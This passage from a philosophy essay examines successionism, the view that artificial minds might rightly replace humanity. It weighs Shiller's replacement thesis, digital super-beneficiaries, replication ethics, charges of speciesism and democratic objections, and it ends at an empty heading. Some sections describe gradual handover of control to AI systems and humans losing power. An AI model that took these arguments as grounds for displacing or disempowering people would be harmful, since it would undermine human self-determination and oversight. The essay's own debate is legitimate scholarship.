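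However, the argument about minds has a gap. The psychological approach identifies which future individual is *me*, and a newly built AI isn't continuous with any of us. It might be the same kind of thing as I am, but so might an alien, and nobody would say humanity had survived because aliens existed. To count as one of us, an AI would presumably need some further connection, such as having learned from us or continued our culture, which brings back the looser links of descent and shared concerns.

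In *'Humanity'*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns discusses the word's many meanings and prefers a narrower definition. According to Sauchelli, she takes humanity to consist of human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, because it may matter to us that those who carry on have human bodies. He replies that she needs to explain why this kinship should matter.

Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies the ethics of human extinction, thinks that people often misunderstand one another because they define extinction differently. In Salon (2023), Torres calls the permanent disappearance of our species *terminal extinction*. If we also leave no successors, it is *final extinction*. Two people can therefore agree that we must prevent human extinction even if one of them means only final extinction and is trying to create the species that will replace us.

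Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, also separates *going extinct*, the process, from *being extinct*, the condition that follows. Torres has used this distinction to analyse extinction caused by superintelligence, mainly where the superintelligence has no moral worth of its own. Worthwhile successors would change the verdict on some views but not others:

| View | What is bad about extinction | What worthwhile successors change |
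|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Only the suffering and early deaths involved in going extinct | Nothing, unless they affect how people live and die |
| Further-loss | Also the loss of what would have come later | They make up for the later goods that they provide |
| Pro-extinctionist | Going extinct can be very bad, but being extinct is better than continuing | They may remove the improvement, if they suffer or do damage as we do |

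Torres mostly favours the equivalence view. On that view, Case 1 is as bad as if the killer had left the world empty, because the same 100 people die early. Case 2 isn't bad at all if everyone is content with it.

The further-loss view covers several losses. If the 100 people lived out their lives and nobody followed, the total would be 20,000 units, and successors would raise it to 44,000. They could also finish our science, if they were interested in it. Some people fear that extinction would mean a "second death" for everyone who had already died, since nobody would remember them. Successors could prevent that by keeping our history, but they couldn't supply any more *human* singing or dancing.

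Torres has described Lavazza and Vilaça's article as exploring a kind of "digital eugenics". In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) protests that the two of them never wanted successors to replace a humanity that could carry on.

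## The argument for replacing humanity and the weight of successor populations

Lavazza and Vilaça want artificial successors only if humanity is about to disappear anyway. Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) goes much further. He argues that once we can make artificial minds whose lives are much better than ours, we morally ought to let them replace us.

### The argument

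1. We will be able to create artificial minds that share every morally relevant trait of ours.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out our vices and frailties.
3. Artificial minds could therefore have significantly better lives than human beings.
4. Land, energy, effort and raw materials are finite, and they would produce more well-being if we spent them on artificial minds.
5. We should make future generations much better off whenever the cost to us is comparatively low, even if our choice changes who will exist.
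6. Humanity could die out at a comparatively low cost to the people alive at the time.
7. Once such minds are possible, we should therefore bring about our own extinction and devote the resources to them.

Shiller calls the conclusion the *Artificial Replacement Thesis*. He takes the first two steps for granted. The first covers consciousness, emotion, creativity and insight, so his successors could fall in love and write novels about existential self-doubt. In support of the second, he points out that evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors to survive, whether or not it made them happy. We age and fall ill, want things we can't have, and are cruel to outsiders. A designer could leave all of this out. (Yudkowsky's worry about fragile values suggests that the designer might also leave out something we would miss.)

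Shiller's thesis is less violent than the word "extinction" suggests. He rules out forcing extinction on people now alive, and he doesn't want anyone to kill themselves. People could have artificial offspring instead of human children, or each generation could be much smaller than the last. He says replacement would be "the good and decent thing" for our species to do, but he doesn't claim that refusing would be wrong, since people may have a right to decide for themselves what kind of children to have. In a footnote, he adds that it is about as plausible to extend the thesis to all other animal life on Earth, because wild animals suffer so much.

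### From not harming future generations to benefiting them

Step 5 is the *Future Beneficence Principle*. Shiller derives it from a principle that he expects more people to accept, the *Future Nonmaleficence Principle*: we should not improve our own well-being at a far greater cost to future generations, even if our choice affects who they will be. It would be wrong, for example, to go on heating the planet for profit and to excuse ourselves on the grounds that the people who suffer would not otherwise have been born. (This is the non-identity problem again.)

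Shiller thinks it is hard to accept this principle and reject the other, because the difference between them is hard to identify. One suggestion is that harming the future is something we do, whereas failing to benefit it is something we merely allow. He distrusts that distinction, suspecting that it seems important partly because people who do harm often intend it, but neither principle mentions intentions.

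Another suggestion is that we must not lower people's well-being but need not raise it. This distinction makes sense when the same people will exist whatever we do. But when our choice determines who exists, it doesn't raise or lower anyone's well-being, because either one group will exist at one level or a different group will exist at another. A rule against lowering well-being can then only mean that we must not choose the future with less of it, which is the same as having to choose the future with more.

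A critic could reply that history has a default course, and that we must not make things worse than they would be if we left it alone. Shiller doubts that history has such a course when the future depends so heavily on our choices. He may be right about climate policy, but human reproduction does seem to have a default. People will keep having children unless they make a very unusual collective decision to stop, and it is strange to say that a couple make the future worse by having a daughter.

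His remaining argument is that benefits must have some weight. Nearly every large policy makes the far future better in some ways and worse in others, and we could hardly adopt any of them if only the harms counted. However, benefits could have enough weight to excuse a harm without giving anyone a reason to act. If a new railway will lead to some fatal accidents and a great deal of happiness, for example, it may be permissible either to build it or not to.

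Case 2, the generational replacement, doesn't need the full principle, because it is a same-number choice and Parfit's reasoning about the woman who should wait three months already favours the better-off newcomers. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu has proposed a *Principle of Procreative Beneficence*, under which parents should select the child likely to have the best life. Shiller says this principle could largely replace his own in the argument, but he prefers his broader one because the benefits would extend beyond the next generation.

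Step 6 depends heavily on the later generations. Shiller sees no reason why the last humans must feel lonely or despairing, since they would have one another and their artificial offspring for company. Scheffler's work on infertility suggests that this may be optimistic, and even moderate despair would cancel the 4,000 units that Case 2 gains. That gain comes from a single generation of successors. Over ten generations it would be 40,000 units, while the loss would be only 20,000 even if the 100 people's lives became worth nothing to them.

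### Imperfection, improvement and diversity

Shiller accepts that our imperfections may make our lives better, but replies that we could make artificial minds imperfect too. It is an achievement to overcome an obstacle that might have defeated you, and people who got whatever they wanted might be happy but have meaningless lives. But we could make artificial minds mortal if mortality is good for them, or neurotic if unhappy love affairs are. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if the human lifespan and the amount of misery in human lives were already exactly right. We don't behave as though they were, since we don't teach our children to be bad with money so that financial stability will mean more to them later.

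We could also try to cure what is wrong with human beings instead of replacing them. Shiller thinks starting afresh will probably be easier, because nobody designed our bodies for repair and many of our psychological failings come from complicated interactions between genes and environment. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, agree that changing a human mind may take more resources than building a happy one, and that a very radical change might destroy the person's identity. Shiller also says that our bodies would still need a lot of food and space, however good our lives became.

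These reasons concern the resources improvement would use, so they have to be weighed against what it would achieve. If the 100 people themselves became successors, the total would be 4,000 units higher than in Case 2. Improvement would then be the better choice unless it used resources that could produce more than 4,000 units elsewhere.

The last objection Shiller considers is about diversity. We protect gorillas and giant pandas even if their lives are less valuable than ours, so perhaps our successors should keep humans around too. He agrees that the world would lose something if we filled it with identical happy minds. But he replies that artificial minds could differ from one another far more than people do, and that humanity has done enormous damage to the diversity of nature. He also questions whether it is fair to create beings who are worse off just to add variety, and suggests that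 a token number of humans could live on in small communities for diversity's sake.

The last two replies don't fit together well. If it is unfair to create humans for the sake of variety, it is unfair to create even a few. Shiller could answer that nobody wrongs these people, because they are glad to be alive and would not otherwise exist. But the same answer would apply equally to a large human population.

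### Traits and particular things

Shiller allows readers to treat his paper as a *reductio*, an argument that discredits an assumption by drawing an unacceptable conclusion from it. He sees three natural ways to resist the argument. The first is to say that we can't create artificial minds, or could never know that we had. He finds this reasonable but precarious, since anyone who hates the conclusion would have no reply if scientists came to understand minds better. The second is to say that we owe future generations very little, which he regards as an extreme view with few supporters. The third is to say that nothing could easily replace what is valuable in us.

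Shiller can't see what this irreplaceable thing would be. The obvious candidate is naturalness, because we are the product of undirected natural forces and designed minds by definition are not. He thinks it would be ad hoc to make naturalness a chief virtue.

Naturalness, however, is a trait, like wit and kindness. Shiller looks for a valuable trait that no designer could reproduce, and doesn't find one. But Ravi loves Amy herself, not a trait that only she could have, and a successor with all of her traits would still be someone else. Similarly, people may want to keep a cathedral or a college although they could build a better one. Shiller's claim is plausible about types of people and things, but these examples involve attachment to particular ones.

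This does limited damage to his thesis, because generational replacement threatens only the particular things that span generations and depend on humans, such as a family line or the species itself. A conservative reason to keep these things could carry some weight against the successors' 4,000 extra units. Shiller comes close to considering such a reason when he discusses diversity, but someone who wants *this* species to continue would not accept an equally unusual one as a substitute.

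His token communities might still satisfy them. If 5 of the 100 newcomers in Case 2 were human, the total would fall only from 44,000 to 43,800 and the species would survive, though that would be little comfort to the many people who had hoped for grandchildren.

### How theories of population value rank the options

Shiller deliberately leaves open why we should improve the future. The explanation matters because some theories that would support his principle also favour killing people.

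The *total view*, which ranks outcomes only by their sum of well-being, puts Case 1 (the killing) first and no replacement last. Within Shiller's principle, only the clause about a comparatively low cost to ourselves prevents the killing. Case 1 does not meet that condition, since the 100 people lose all 20,000 of their units, while the newcomers get 28,000 more than human children would have had.

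But the word "comparatively" makes the protection depend on the size of the gain. If successors had 60 units a year, killing the 100 people would still mean a loss of 20,000 units, but the successors would have 240,000 more than in Case 2. The loss would then be only a twelfth of the gain, which might well count as comparatively low. Shiller would still reject the killing because he rules out force, but that is a separate commitment that doesn't follow from his principle.

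The *average view* ranks outcomes by well-being per individual. Counting only future well-being, the average is 200 units without replacement and 220 in Case 2. In Case 1, the average depends on how long successors live. If 100 successors live for 80 years each, there are 48,000 units among 200 individuals, including those killed, and the average is 240. If successors live for 40 years and a second generation follows, there are 300 individuals and the average is 160. The average view therefore ranks the killing best in the first version and worst in the second, although both have the same number of equally happy successors at any moment. It is hard to believe that longer successor lives could make the killing acceptable.

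The average view would also count against some token communities. Adding five happy human children, with 200 units each, to Case 2's 100 successors would lower the average slightly, even though nobody would be worse off.

On a narrow individual-affecting view, Case 1 is wrong and Case 2 is neither better nor worse than no replacement. Shulman and Bostrom point out that on a strict version of this view, we would have no duty to create happy digital minds, and would have a duty not to create them if they would harm people who already exist. They also point out a drawback, which is that we would have no reason to limit climate change for the sake of people whose existence depends on what we do.

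Some philosophers therefore prefer an *asymmetric* view, on which we have reason not to create miserable lives but no reason to create happy ones. A risk that the successors would suffer would count against Case 2, but their likely happiness would not count in its favour. The view is a weak defence of humanity, however, because it also counts against having human children, some of whom are bound to have miserable lives.

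According to a wide individual-affecting view, it can be good for someone to exist. Each successor in Case 2 would have a life worth 240 units to them, and each human child a life worth 200. We would therefore have a stronger reason to create the successors than the children, for their own sakes and not to increase a total. The view doesn't determine how much these benefits weigh against losses to people who already exist. If both count equally, Case 1 ranks first again. If one unit for existing people counts for more than 1.4 units for newcomers, Case 1 ranks last.

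| View | No replacement | Case 1: killing and replacing | Case 2: generational replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 40,000 | 48,000 | 44,000 |
| Average, if successors in Case 1 live 80 years | 200 | 240 | 220 |
| Average, if successors in Case 1 live 40 years | 200 | 160 | 220 |
| Narrow individual-affecting | Joint first | Last | Joint first |
| Wide individual-affecting, with equal weights | 40,000 | 48,000 | 44,000 |

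Case 2 is not worse than no replacement on any of these views. Someone who wants human children to come next will have to appeal to a different view or deny that the successors would be happier.

### Minds that need very little

In the discussion so far, one successor replaces each human. But artificial minds might need so few resources that many could live on what one human needs. Shulman and Bostrom call a being a *super-beneficiary* if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The idea comes from Robert Nozick, who objected to utilitarianism by imagining "utility monsters" that gain so much from everything they consume that utilitarianism would require us to sacrifice ourselves to them. Shulman and Bostrom avoid the word "monster" because it might offend such beings.

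"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" describes nine ways in which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. The simplest is that they could need less energy to live than humans do. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Speed would add to this, because a mind on fast enough hardware might experience thousands of years in one calendar year.

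The experiences could also be better. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them nearly as much. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution may therefore have made our worst pains more intense than our greatest pleasures. Designers could make minds whose pleasures were as intense as the pain of the worst torture and didn't fade through boredom. They could also choose the size of the minds, and human size is unlikely to be the most efficient. If a mind's well-being grows more slowly than the resources needed to build it, tiny minds are the most efficient, and if it grows faster, a few gigantic ones are.

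People who don't think that well-being consists in pleasure face the same problem. Suppose well-being is getting what you want. A digital mind could want only that at least fourteen stars exist, and it would never be disappointed. Most of us will doubt that such a mind has a wonderful life, and some theories exclude preferences that seem unreasonable. But Shulman and Bostrom think designers could also give minds strong desires for love, knowledge and achievement, and virtual worlds where those desires are easy to satisfy.

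In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, David Mathers complains that the argument conflates two ways of outweighing a human. A super-beneficiary is defined as a single individual who benefits more than any human could. Yet the first of the nine routes is that digital minds can reproduce quickly, which increases their number but not how much any one of them can benefit. This matters to anyone who refuses to add up small benefits across many individuals. Such a person could save Anna's life rather than give a million minds a moment's pleasure each, but would find it harder to choose Anna over one mind that was about to lose a million years of bliss.

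Large numbers also make the theories of population value disagree. Suppose the energy that would have supported 100 human children for 40 years supports 12,000 digital minds instead. If each digital mind has only 1 unit a year, they have 480,000 units in total, compared with the children's 20,000. On the total view, the successors are now preferable even though their lives are much worse than ours. Parfit called the general result the *Repugnant Conclusion*: for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. On the average view, the digital minds are the worse option, since the average would fall from 200 units to about 41. Shiller's thesis doesn't apply to them, because it requires successors with significantly better lives.

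Shulman and Bostrom give a reason to doubt that his point about scarce resources supports extinction, even though super-beneficiaries seem to strengthen it. They compare three policies: giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. For a total utilitarian, the third policy is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. For an ordinary human, it may be more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world so much richer. If these figures are even roughly right, our extinction would free up very little that the successors needed. A total utilitarian who was certain of the theory would still want super-beneficiaries to have the last 0.01%, but anyone slightly unsure would have a good reason to leave it to humans.

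It is less clear that the compromise would last. The humans would be a tiny minority among far more capable minds, and others could repeatedly argue that the humans' share of resources would do much more good elsewhere. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has used a similar worry to argue that we have reason not to create such beings at all, because once they existed, they would have a stronger claim than we do to whatever we need.

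### Whether copies count in full

The cheapest way to produce 12,000 happy minds may be to make one and copy it. In *Replication Ethics*, Adrian Kent (2019) asks whether the copies would be worth as much as 12,000 different individuals.

He imagines that Alice, Bob and many others are 21 years old and terminally ill, with undamaged brains. We can scan them before they die and run the rest of their lives as computer simulations. Each simulation includes a world rich enough for a good life, and nothing that happens in it affects anyone outside. We can simulate *N* different people, or we can simulate Alice *N* times, with exactly the same events each time. If each life has value *V*, both options are worth *N* × *V*, and simulating Alice is cheaper because it takes only one scan.

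Many people would still prefer to give *N* people a life each. Kent distinguishes *replication inferiority*, the view that *N* identical lives are worth less than *N* different ones, from *replication futility*, the view that repeating a life adds no value. Bostrom and Shulman, who think that two runs of a program produce twice as much experience, would presumably reject futility.

Kent finds it hard to believe that a billion identical Alices would be as good as a billion different people. The usual explanation for why an eleventh orange is worth less than the first, that people get tired of oranges, doesn't apply here, because nobody meets the Alices and no Alice remembers being any of the others. Kent also says that if someone promised him an extra year of life as a simulation, he would hardly be more grateful to learn that identical copies would live the same year. Part of this preference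 for different people may be about fairness, since Alice would get *N* lives and everyone else would get none.

Another, more theoretical argument for Futility is that if experience depends only on how a system processes information, there may be no fact about how many times a given experience occurs. For example, if you think of every wire in a computer as two thinner wires side by side, it is unclear whether you have one computer or two.

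Kent discusses lives worth living, but the view that repeating a life adds nothing is much harder to accept for lives that are not worth living. Suppose that 1,000 identical copies of Alice are in agony and we can stop the pain of 999 of them. If repetition adds nothing, stopping their pain would achieve nothing. A defender could say that repeated suffering counts in full while repeated joy does not, but would then have to explain the difference. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status, however they came into existence. On that principle, a copy's claim on our help can't depend on whether it was the first.

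Suppose a single point in one Alice's field of vision briefly changes colour. Her life is no longer identical to the others, but it would be absurd if this change gave it the full value of a new life. Kent infers that whatever we say about identical lives must be almost as true of very similar ones.

This result is uncomfortable because someone could apply it to people. Discounting similar lives requires a measure of similarity, and a snob might decide that the residents of one suburb were all much the same. Kent warns that such arguments could be thinly disguised attempts to dehumanise a group. He thinks every sensible measure might treat any two people alive today as completely dissimilar, though he can't prove it, and he wonders whether we would say the same of two worker ants.

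Suppose the 100 successors in Case 2 are copies who all live the same life, worth 240 units. If each counts in full, together they are worth 24,000 units. If futility is true, they are worth 240. If copies after the first are discounted, the successors are better than human children only when each of those copies retains more than about 83% of its value. A fairly mild version of replication inferiority could therefore reverse the ranking.

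Giving less weight to lives that resemble one another wouldn't weaken the case for replacing us with a varied population of successors, and Shiller expects artificial minds to be more varied than we are. Kent even notes that doing so strengthens the case for feeding Nozick's utility monster, because humans are similar to one another and there is only one monster.

### Discounting lives with no connection to ours

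Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, discounts repetition too, as part of a theory in which lives also count for less if they have little connection with ours. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, and his theory is about what an individual or a community has reason to care about. He thinks of each community as a *pattern* of memories, relationships, values and projects. Anyone who carries part of the pattern has some *connectedness* to it, from 0 to 1. The community should aim for the highest possible value of

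*S* = the sum, over all individuals, of *c* × *w*,

where *c* is an individual's connectedness and *w* is their well-being.

Hendrycks divides the credit for each piece of the pattern among the individuals who carry it, using a method from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. If Ravi is the only one left who remembers how he met Amy, he gets all the credit for that memory. If only four people speak a language, each gets a quarter of the credit. A thousand identical copies of a mind together get no more credit than one copy would. Hendrycks compares deleting 999 of them to shredding 999 of the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*.

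He claims that this way of sharing credit prevents replacement. His example is a hundred trillion AIs with lives barely worth living, whose total well-being is greater than that of a billion joyful humans. The AIs have only generic things in common with us, such as language and general knowledge. However many of them there are, they divide a fixed amount of credit, and they take some of it from the people who had it before. Suppose that *M* newcomers join *N* existing people, and that *g* is the generic proportion of the pattern. The community's score then changes by about

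*g* × *M*/(*N* + *M*) × (newcomers' well-being − existing people's well-being).

The newcomers in the example are worse off than the people they join, so the score falls.

Shiller's successors would be better off than we are, which makes the change positive. To see how much difference this makes, let 100 people have 5 units of well-being a year, and suppose that 40% of their pattern is generic. (The 40% is invented for illustration.) They carry the whole pattern between them, so their score is 5. Then 900 strangers arrive who share only the generic part, and either join the 100 people or replace them:

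| Strangers' well-being per year | Score if they join the 100 people | Score if they replace the 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 60 | 24.8 | 24 |

Barely happy strangers lower the score in both columns, as Hendrycks says they should. Strangers with 6 units raise it if they join but not if they replace anyone, because the 60% of the pattern that only the people carried would be lost. The formula therefore makes replacement harder to justify, but happy enough strangers can still justify it. If they have more than 12.5 units, replacing the people scores higher than the original 5. If they have more than 80, it also scores higher than living alongside the people, who would take up a share of the generic credit that happier minds could have.

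Weighting welfare by connectedness would fully protect us only from successors who shared nothing with us, because their happiness would then count for nothing. But their suffering would also count for nothing, so a trillion such minds could be in agony without changing the community's score. If they shared the generic part of the pattern, their agony would count, but only up to a ceiling, so a trillion victims would be hardly worse than a million. Hendrycks suggests a variant that gives extra weight to severe suffering, but it still multiplies the result by connectedness and keeps the ceiling.

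The formula also has no term for species. If the 100 people in Case 2 raised artificial offspring who learned their songs and family stories as well as human children would, those offspring would carry just as much of the pattern and, being happier, would score higher. Hendrycks wants AIs to enter society slowly, through particular roles and lasting relationships, so he would object to a sudden replacement by strangers. But he would need another reason to object to successors whom the last humans had raised and loved.

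## Whether humans may prefer a human future

Many people would say that being human is reason enough to want humans to come after them, however lovable the alternative. Some supporters of *successionism*, the view that it would be acceptable or good for artificial minds to succeed humanity, call this preference a prejudice.

### The charge of speciesism

The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, and Singer made it famous by comparing our treatment of animals with racism and sexism. The best-known use of the word about AI comes from a party. *Should The Future Be Human?* quotes a Business Insider report that at Elon Musk's 44th birthday celebration, in 2015, the Google co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Musk reportedly replied that yes, he was pro-human. This is a second-hand account of a quarrel between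 friends, and it doesn't include Page's reasons. Spelled out, the argument might go like this:

1. It is wrong to favour some individuals over others because of a trait that doesn't matter morally. That is what is wrong with racism.
2. Belonging to a particular species is a trait of this sort. What matters is whether someone can feel, love and make plans.
3. The successors would have every trait that does matter, at least as fully as we do.
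4. It is therefore wrong to prefer a human future to an equally good successor future just because it is human.

Even if we grant the third premise, as the word "successors" usually leads us to, the conclusion still doesn't follow. The first premise is about favouring some individuals over others, as racism does, and racism has victims. If the 100 people have human children instead of making successors, no successor loses anything, because none exists. The argument needs a further premise, that it is also wrong to prefer a *future* because of an irrelevant trait of whoever lives in it.

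Preferring a human future can resemble racism, but the resemblance is much closer if artificial minds already exist. Suppose the residents of a town want everyone in the next generation to be white. Their wish is racist even if nobody has yet conceived the children it would exclude. It also insults the non-white people who live there now, and carrying it out would require driving them away or stopping them from having families. A wish for human children does nothing like this if no artificial minds exist yet. Once they do exist, telling a conscious machine that there must never be any more of its kind would sound a lot like the residents' wish.

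Alexander answers the charge by asking whether it was racist of Native Americans not to want English colonists to wipe them out. He thinks this would be a very strange use of the word. In his view, rights to life, liberty and property come first, and beings who would kill us to take our place aren't as superior as they think. This answer works for Case 1, where someone kills the 100 people, because Anna may defend herself against a killer of any race or species. But it doesn't cover generational replacement, where nobody attacks her.

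### The point of view of the universe

Bernard Williams gave one of the most famous replies to the charge of speciesism in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published in 2006, after his death. He was writing about animals, although his last example is about visitors from space.

Williams accepts that human beings have no special importance to the universe, but he adds that nothing else does either, because the universe has no point of view. No perspective exists outside all the creatures who care about things, so there is none from which humans could be unimportant. We can only ask what matters to us, and it matters to us that someone is human. Williams thinks we should also care about the suffering of other creatures, but he considers this another human concern rather than a requirement imposed from outside.

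He also thinks that the comparison with racism fails. A racist employer who turns someone away seldom treats her race as a sufficient explanation. Instead, the employer falsely claims that she is lazy or dishonest. But people openly give "he's a human being" as a reason for pulling a stranger out of a river, and they aren't hiding a false belief about the stranger when they say it.

In Williams's final example, benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens arrive, study our history and conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until someone removes us. A person who had worked hard to overcome the human prejudice might agree with them and want to help. Williams thinks the only question left for this person is which side they are on.

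That question has a bad history. A white settler who defended the people his neighbours were driving off their land might well have been asked it, and he would have been right to ignore it. The contrast between the employer and the rescuer is not very secure either, since it depends on how racists happen to argue. An employer who simply said "because she's black" would be just as racist as one who made an excuse.

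Successionists don't have to argue from the universe's point of view either. Shiller is a human who cares about well-being no matter who has it, and he asks other humans to do the same. Impartial concern is one of the things humans value, so Williams's view of where value comes from doesn't rule it out.

Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) takes a position similar to Williams's. Samuel writes that value is always value to someone, and that we are valuable to us. Both claims seem right, but successors would be valuable to themselves in the same way.

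Successionism is harder to reject than it looks. If its opponents say that people may pursue their own goals without justifying them in neutral terms, engineers who want to build a successor can say the same, and so can the successor. Whoever is strongest will then get the future, and that probably won't be us. If opponents instead propose a neutral standard for judging futures, successors might meet it better than humans do. A possible solution is to look for rules that parties with different goals could all live by, such as a rule against killing, without first settling whose goals are best.

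### Preferring your own kind

In *why i am not a successionist* (2025), Nina Panickssery objects to succession because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her family to strangers with similar traits. She does not claim that biological humans are more valuable by a neutral standard, and agrees that such a definition of value would be hard to justify. But she wouldn't kill or sterilise her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. Cohen had a similar attachment to his eraser, which he did not want replaced. Panickssery complains that successionists leave no room for this sort of preference.

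She can accept change if it is very gradual improvement, with each generation coming from the last and approving of the next. Our own evolution from apes was roughly like that. She contrasts this with an imagined case in which chimps raise llamas for meat until the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. She thinks the chimps have no reason to be pleased about this, even though the llamas may be splendid. She would even consider letting her family live and have descendants inside a very fast simulation, if every generation in it had a full life and wasn't just a step on the way to the final one.

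A preference for a human future might only break ties, favoring human children over successors who would be exactly as happy, or it might give each unit of human well-being more weight than a unit of successor well-being. In Case 2, the generational replacement, 100 successors have 24,000 units where 100 human children would have 20,000, so each human unit would have to count for more than 1.2 successor units to reverse the ranking. If the successors had 60 units a year instead of 6, the threshold would be 12. Many parents would let a stranger's child go without a great deal for the sake of their own, but a factor of 12 is hard to justify for people one will never meet.

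Panickssery describes her preference for a human future as hardwired by biology. That explains the preference but doesn't justify it, because we resist many impulses that evolution gave us, including the urge to hurt people who get in our way. Her argument works only if this is an impulse we are glad to have. Most people are glad to love their families, but they may be less sure about loyalty to their whole species.

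The most serious worry is that a racist could make the same argument. He could say that he has nothing against other races but prefers his own, which he sees as a sort of extended family. Anyone who thinks Panickssery's preference is innocent needs to explain why the racist's isn't.

One answer is that family love depends on relationships. Maya's father has looked after her for years, and nobody thinks he is a bigot for paying her exam fees and not a stranger's. The racist has no such history with most members of his race. But Panickssery has none with most humans either, let alone with those who will be born in two hundred years. Relationships would justify preferring one's own grandchildren, and perhaps the people they will know, but they don't easily justify preferring humanity as a whole.

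A better answer compares how the two preferences affect others. A couple who want a baby of their own rather than an adopted child may be leaving an orphan without a home, but we don't usually accuse them of prejudice. People have much more freedom to decide whom to bring into the world than to treat those already in it unequally. If a human and a conscious machine were in equal pain, and Ravi gave the only remedy to the human because she was human, he would need a much stronger justification than the couple. One can therefore consistently prefer that humans come next and still refuse to count the interests of existing artificial minds for less.

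The economist Robin Hanson uses the family argument in favour of AIs, which he thinks are literally our descendants. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* (2026), he claims that evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals, even similar ones, and indulgent towards descendants, even very different ones. In the general theory of natural selection, a descendant is anything that an earlier thing causes, through DNA or some other means, to resemble it and to produce similar things in turn. Humans have changed mostly through culture for hundreds of thousands of years, and AIs are now inheriting nearly all the culture they can absorb.

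By this definition, a novel is its author's descendant, and so, technically, is a pebble that moves because you kicked another pebble into it. Hanson knows this, but says the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit the most from us and are likely to spread. That is advice about how to have a lasting influence on the universe, and a mother may love her son without caring at all about her influence. A commenter on Hanson's post similarly argued that people are attached to particular human beings and to humanity, but rarely to descendants as such.

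### Humanity as something worth keeping

If the preference for humans needs support, the value of humanity itself might provide it. In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), the philosopher Johann Frick argues that humanity has final value, and that the right response to this value is to make sure humanity survives.

Many people think we have no reason to create someone just because they would be happy, yet they also think it would be terrible if humanity came to an end. Frick asks how the absence of all future people could be so bad if the absence of each one is no loss. He answers that the value belongs to humanity, not only to the individuals in it. Someone who values tigers as a species wants there to be tigers in a thousand years, but they don't need to want as many tigers as possible or to think that any particular cub had a claim to be born.

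This would give the 100 people a reason to have human children in Case 2, even if nobody alive minded the alternative. Such a reason was hard to derive from the other principles.

It is less clear why humanity has final value. Frick mentions things like language, reasoning, morality, art and science. Successors would have all of these, so if humanity deserves to survive because of them, its successors should do just as well. A defender can reply that this confuses what makes something valuable with the thing that has the value. The *Mona Lisa* is valuable partly because it is beautiful, but we don't stop caring about it when someone produces another beautiful painting. In the same way, humanity itself could matter because of what it can do, even if its successors could do the same things.

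Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, offers a different justification in *The Silent Consensus* (2026). He calls himself an "unapologetic human chauvinist" and says our place in the world rests on our past, not our intellect. Humans built the first societies, wondered about the stars, and discovered ethics and law. He describes civilisation as a flame that we have tended and that belongs to us. An advantage of appealing to the past is that no future machine can outdo us in this respect, since nobody else can have done what our ancestors did.

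But Amy's newborn son didn't do any of it either. He will share in the inheritance because people will teach him to speak, sing and argue, and they could teach an artificial mind in much the same way. Ball concedes that machines trained on most of what humans have written are heirs in some sense. If only the baby is an heir in some further sense, that must be because of his parentage, and then the past alone doesn't explain the difference.

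The racial version of the objection applies here as well, since white supremacists also say their race has a value that calls for its survival. One reply is that races differ very little in anything worth preserving as such, whereas the human species is the only one we know of that has produced mathematics or funerals. We also sympathise with some smaller groups who want to continue. It isn't racist for the last speakers of a language to hope their grandchildren will speak it, though it would be wrong to forbid those grandchildren to marry outsiders. In such cases we usually condemn the method, or the contempt for other people, more than the wish to go on existing.

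Frick's reason is also easier to satisfy than its supporters might like, because the token human communities that Shiller suggests would be enough for humanity to survive.

### Who has a say

Another defence holds that the decision belongs to the people whose future it is, whatever the best future would be. Having a better plan does not entitle anyone else to decide for them, so this defence does not need to compare humans with successors.

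The closest recent statement of this idea comes from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in November 2026 that AI should remain subject to democratic control. In the statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), Amodei recalls that supporters of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but says that even if it were true, people shouldn't give up self-determination for efficiency, and he thinks the same argument applies "word for word" to government by AI. Ball makes a similar point when he says that he doesn't lose his standing as a citizen if his neighbour has better judgment than he does.

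If your neighbour's better judgment doesn't entitle him to run your life, the prospect of happier children doesn't entitle him to have children in place of yours. This defence of preferring a human future therefore works even if our successors would be better than us in every way. It also explains why the llamas are wrong to sterilise the chimps without asking.

That doesn't settle what the 100 people should choose, though. A vote can show who had the authority to decide, but the majority may be prejudiced and the decision may be a bad one. Anyone deciding how to vote on generational replacement still has to ask whether to prefer humans.

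Unanimous agreement is also unlikely. Suppose 98 of the 100 want only successors, and the other two want a human baby. If the couple have a child in place of one successor, the total in Case 2 falls from 44,000 units to 43,960. It would be hard to justify overriding their wishes for the sake of 40 units, and people who favour successors could readily make such an exception. With enough such couples, the population would be mixed rather than replaced.

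A subtler difficulty is that people can agree to every step without agreeing to where the steps lead. Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and run factories better than any human. If human managers only slow the company down, they have a strong incentive to hand over control, and so do the managers of its competitors. Eventually the market may serve machines at least as much as people, even though no machine has rebelled and nobody wanted humans to lose power. Families could end up in a similar position if each couple, for good reasons of its own, put off having children and brought up an artificial child instead. Consent would then require not only the absence of force but also a chance for people to consider the whole outcome while they could still turn back.

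### The torch and the flame

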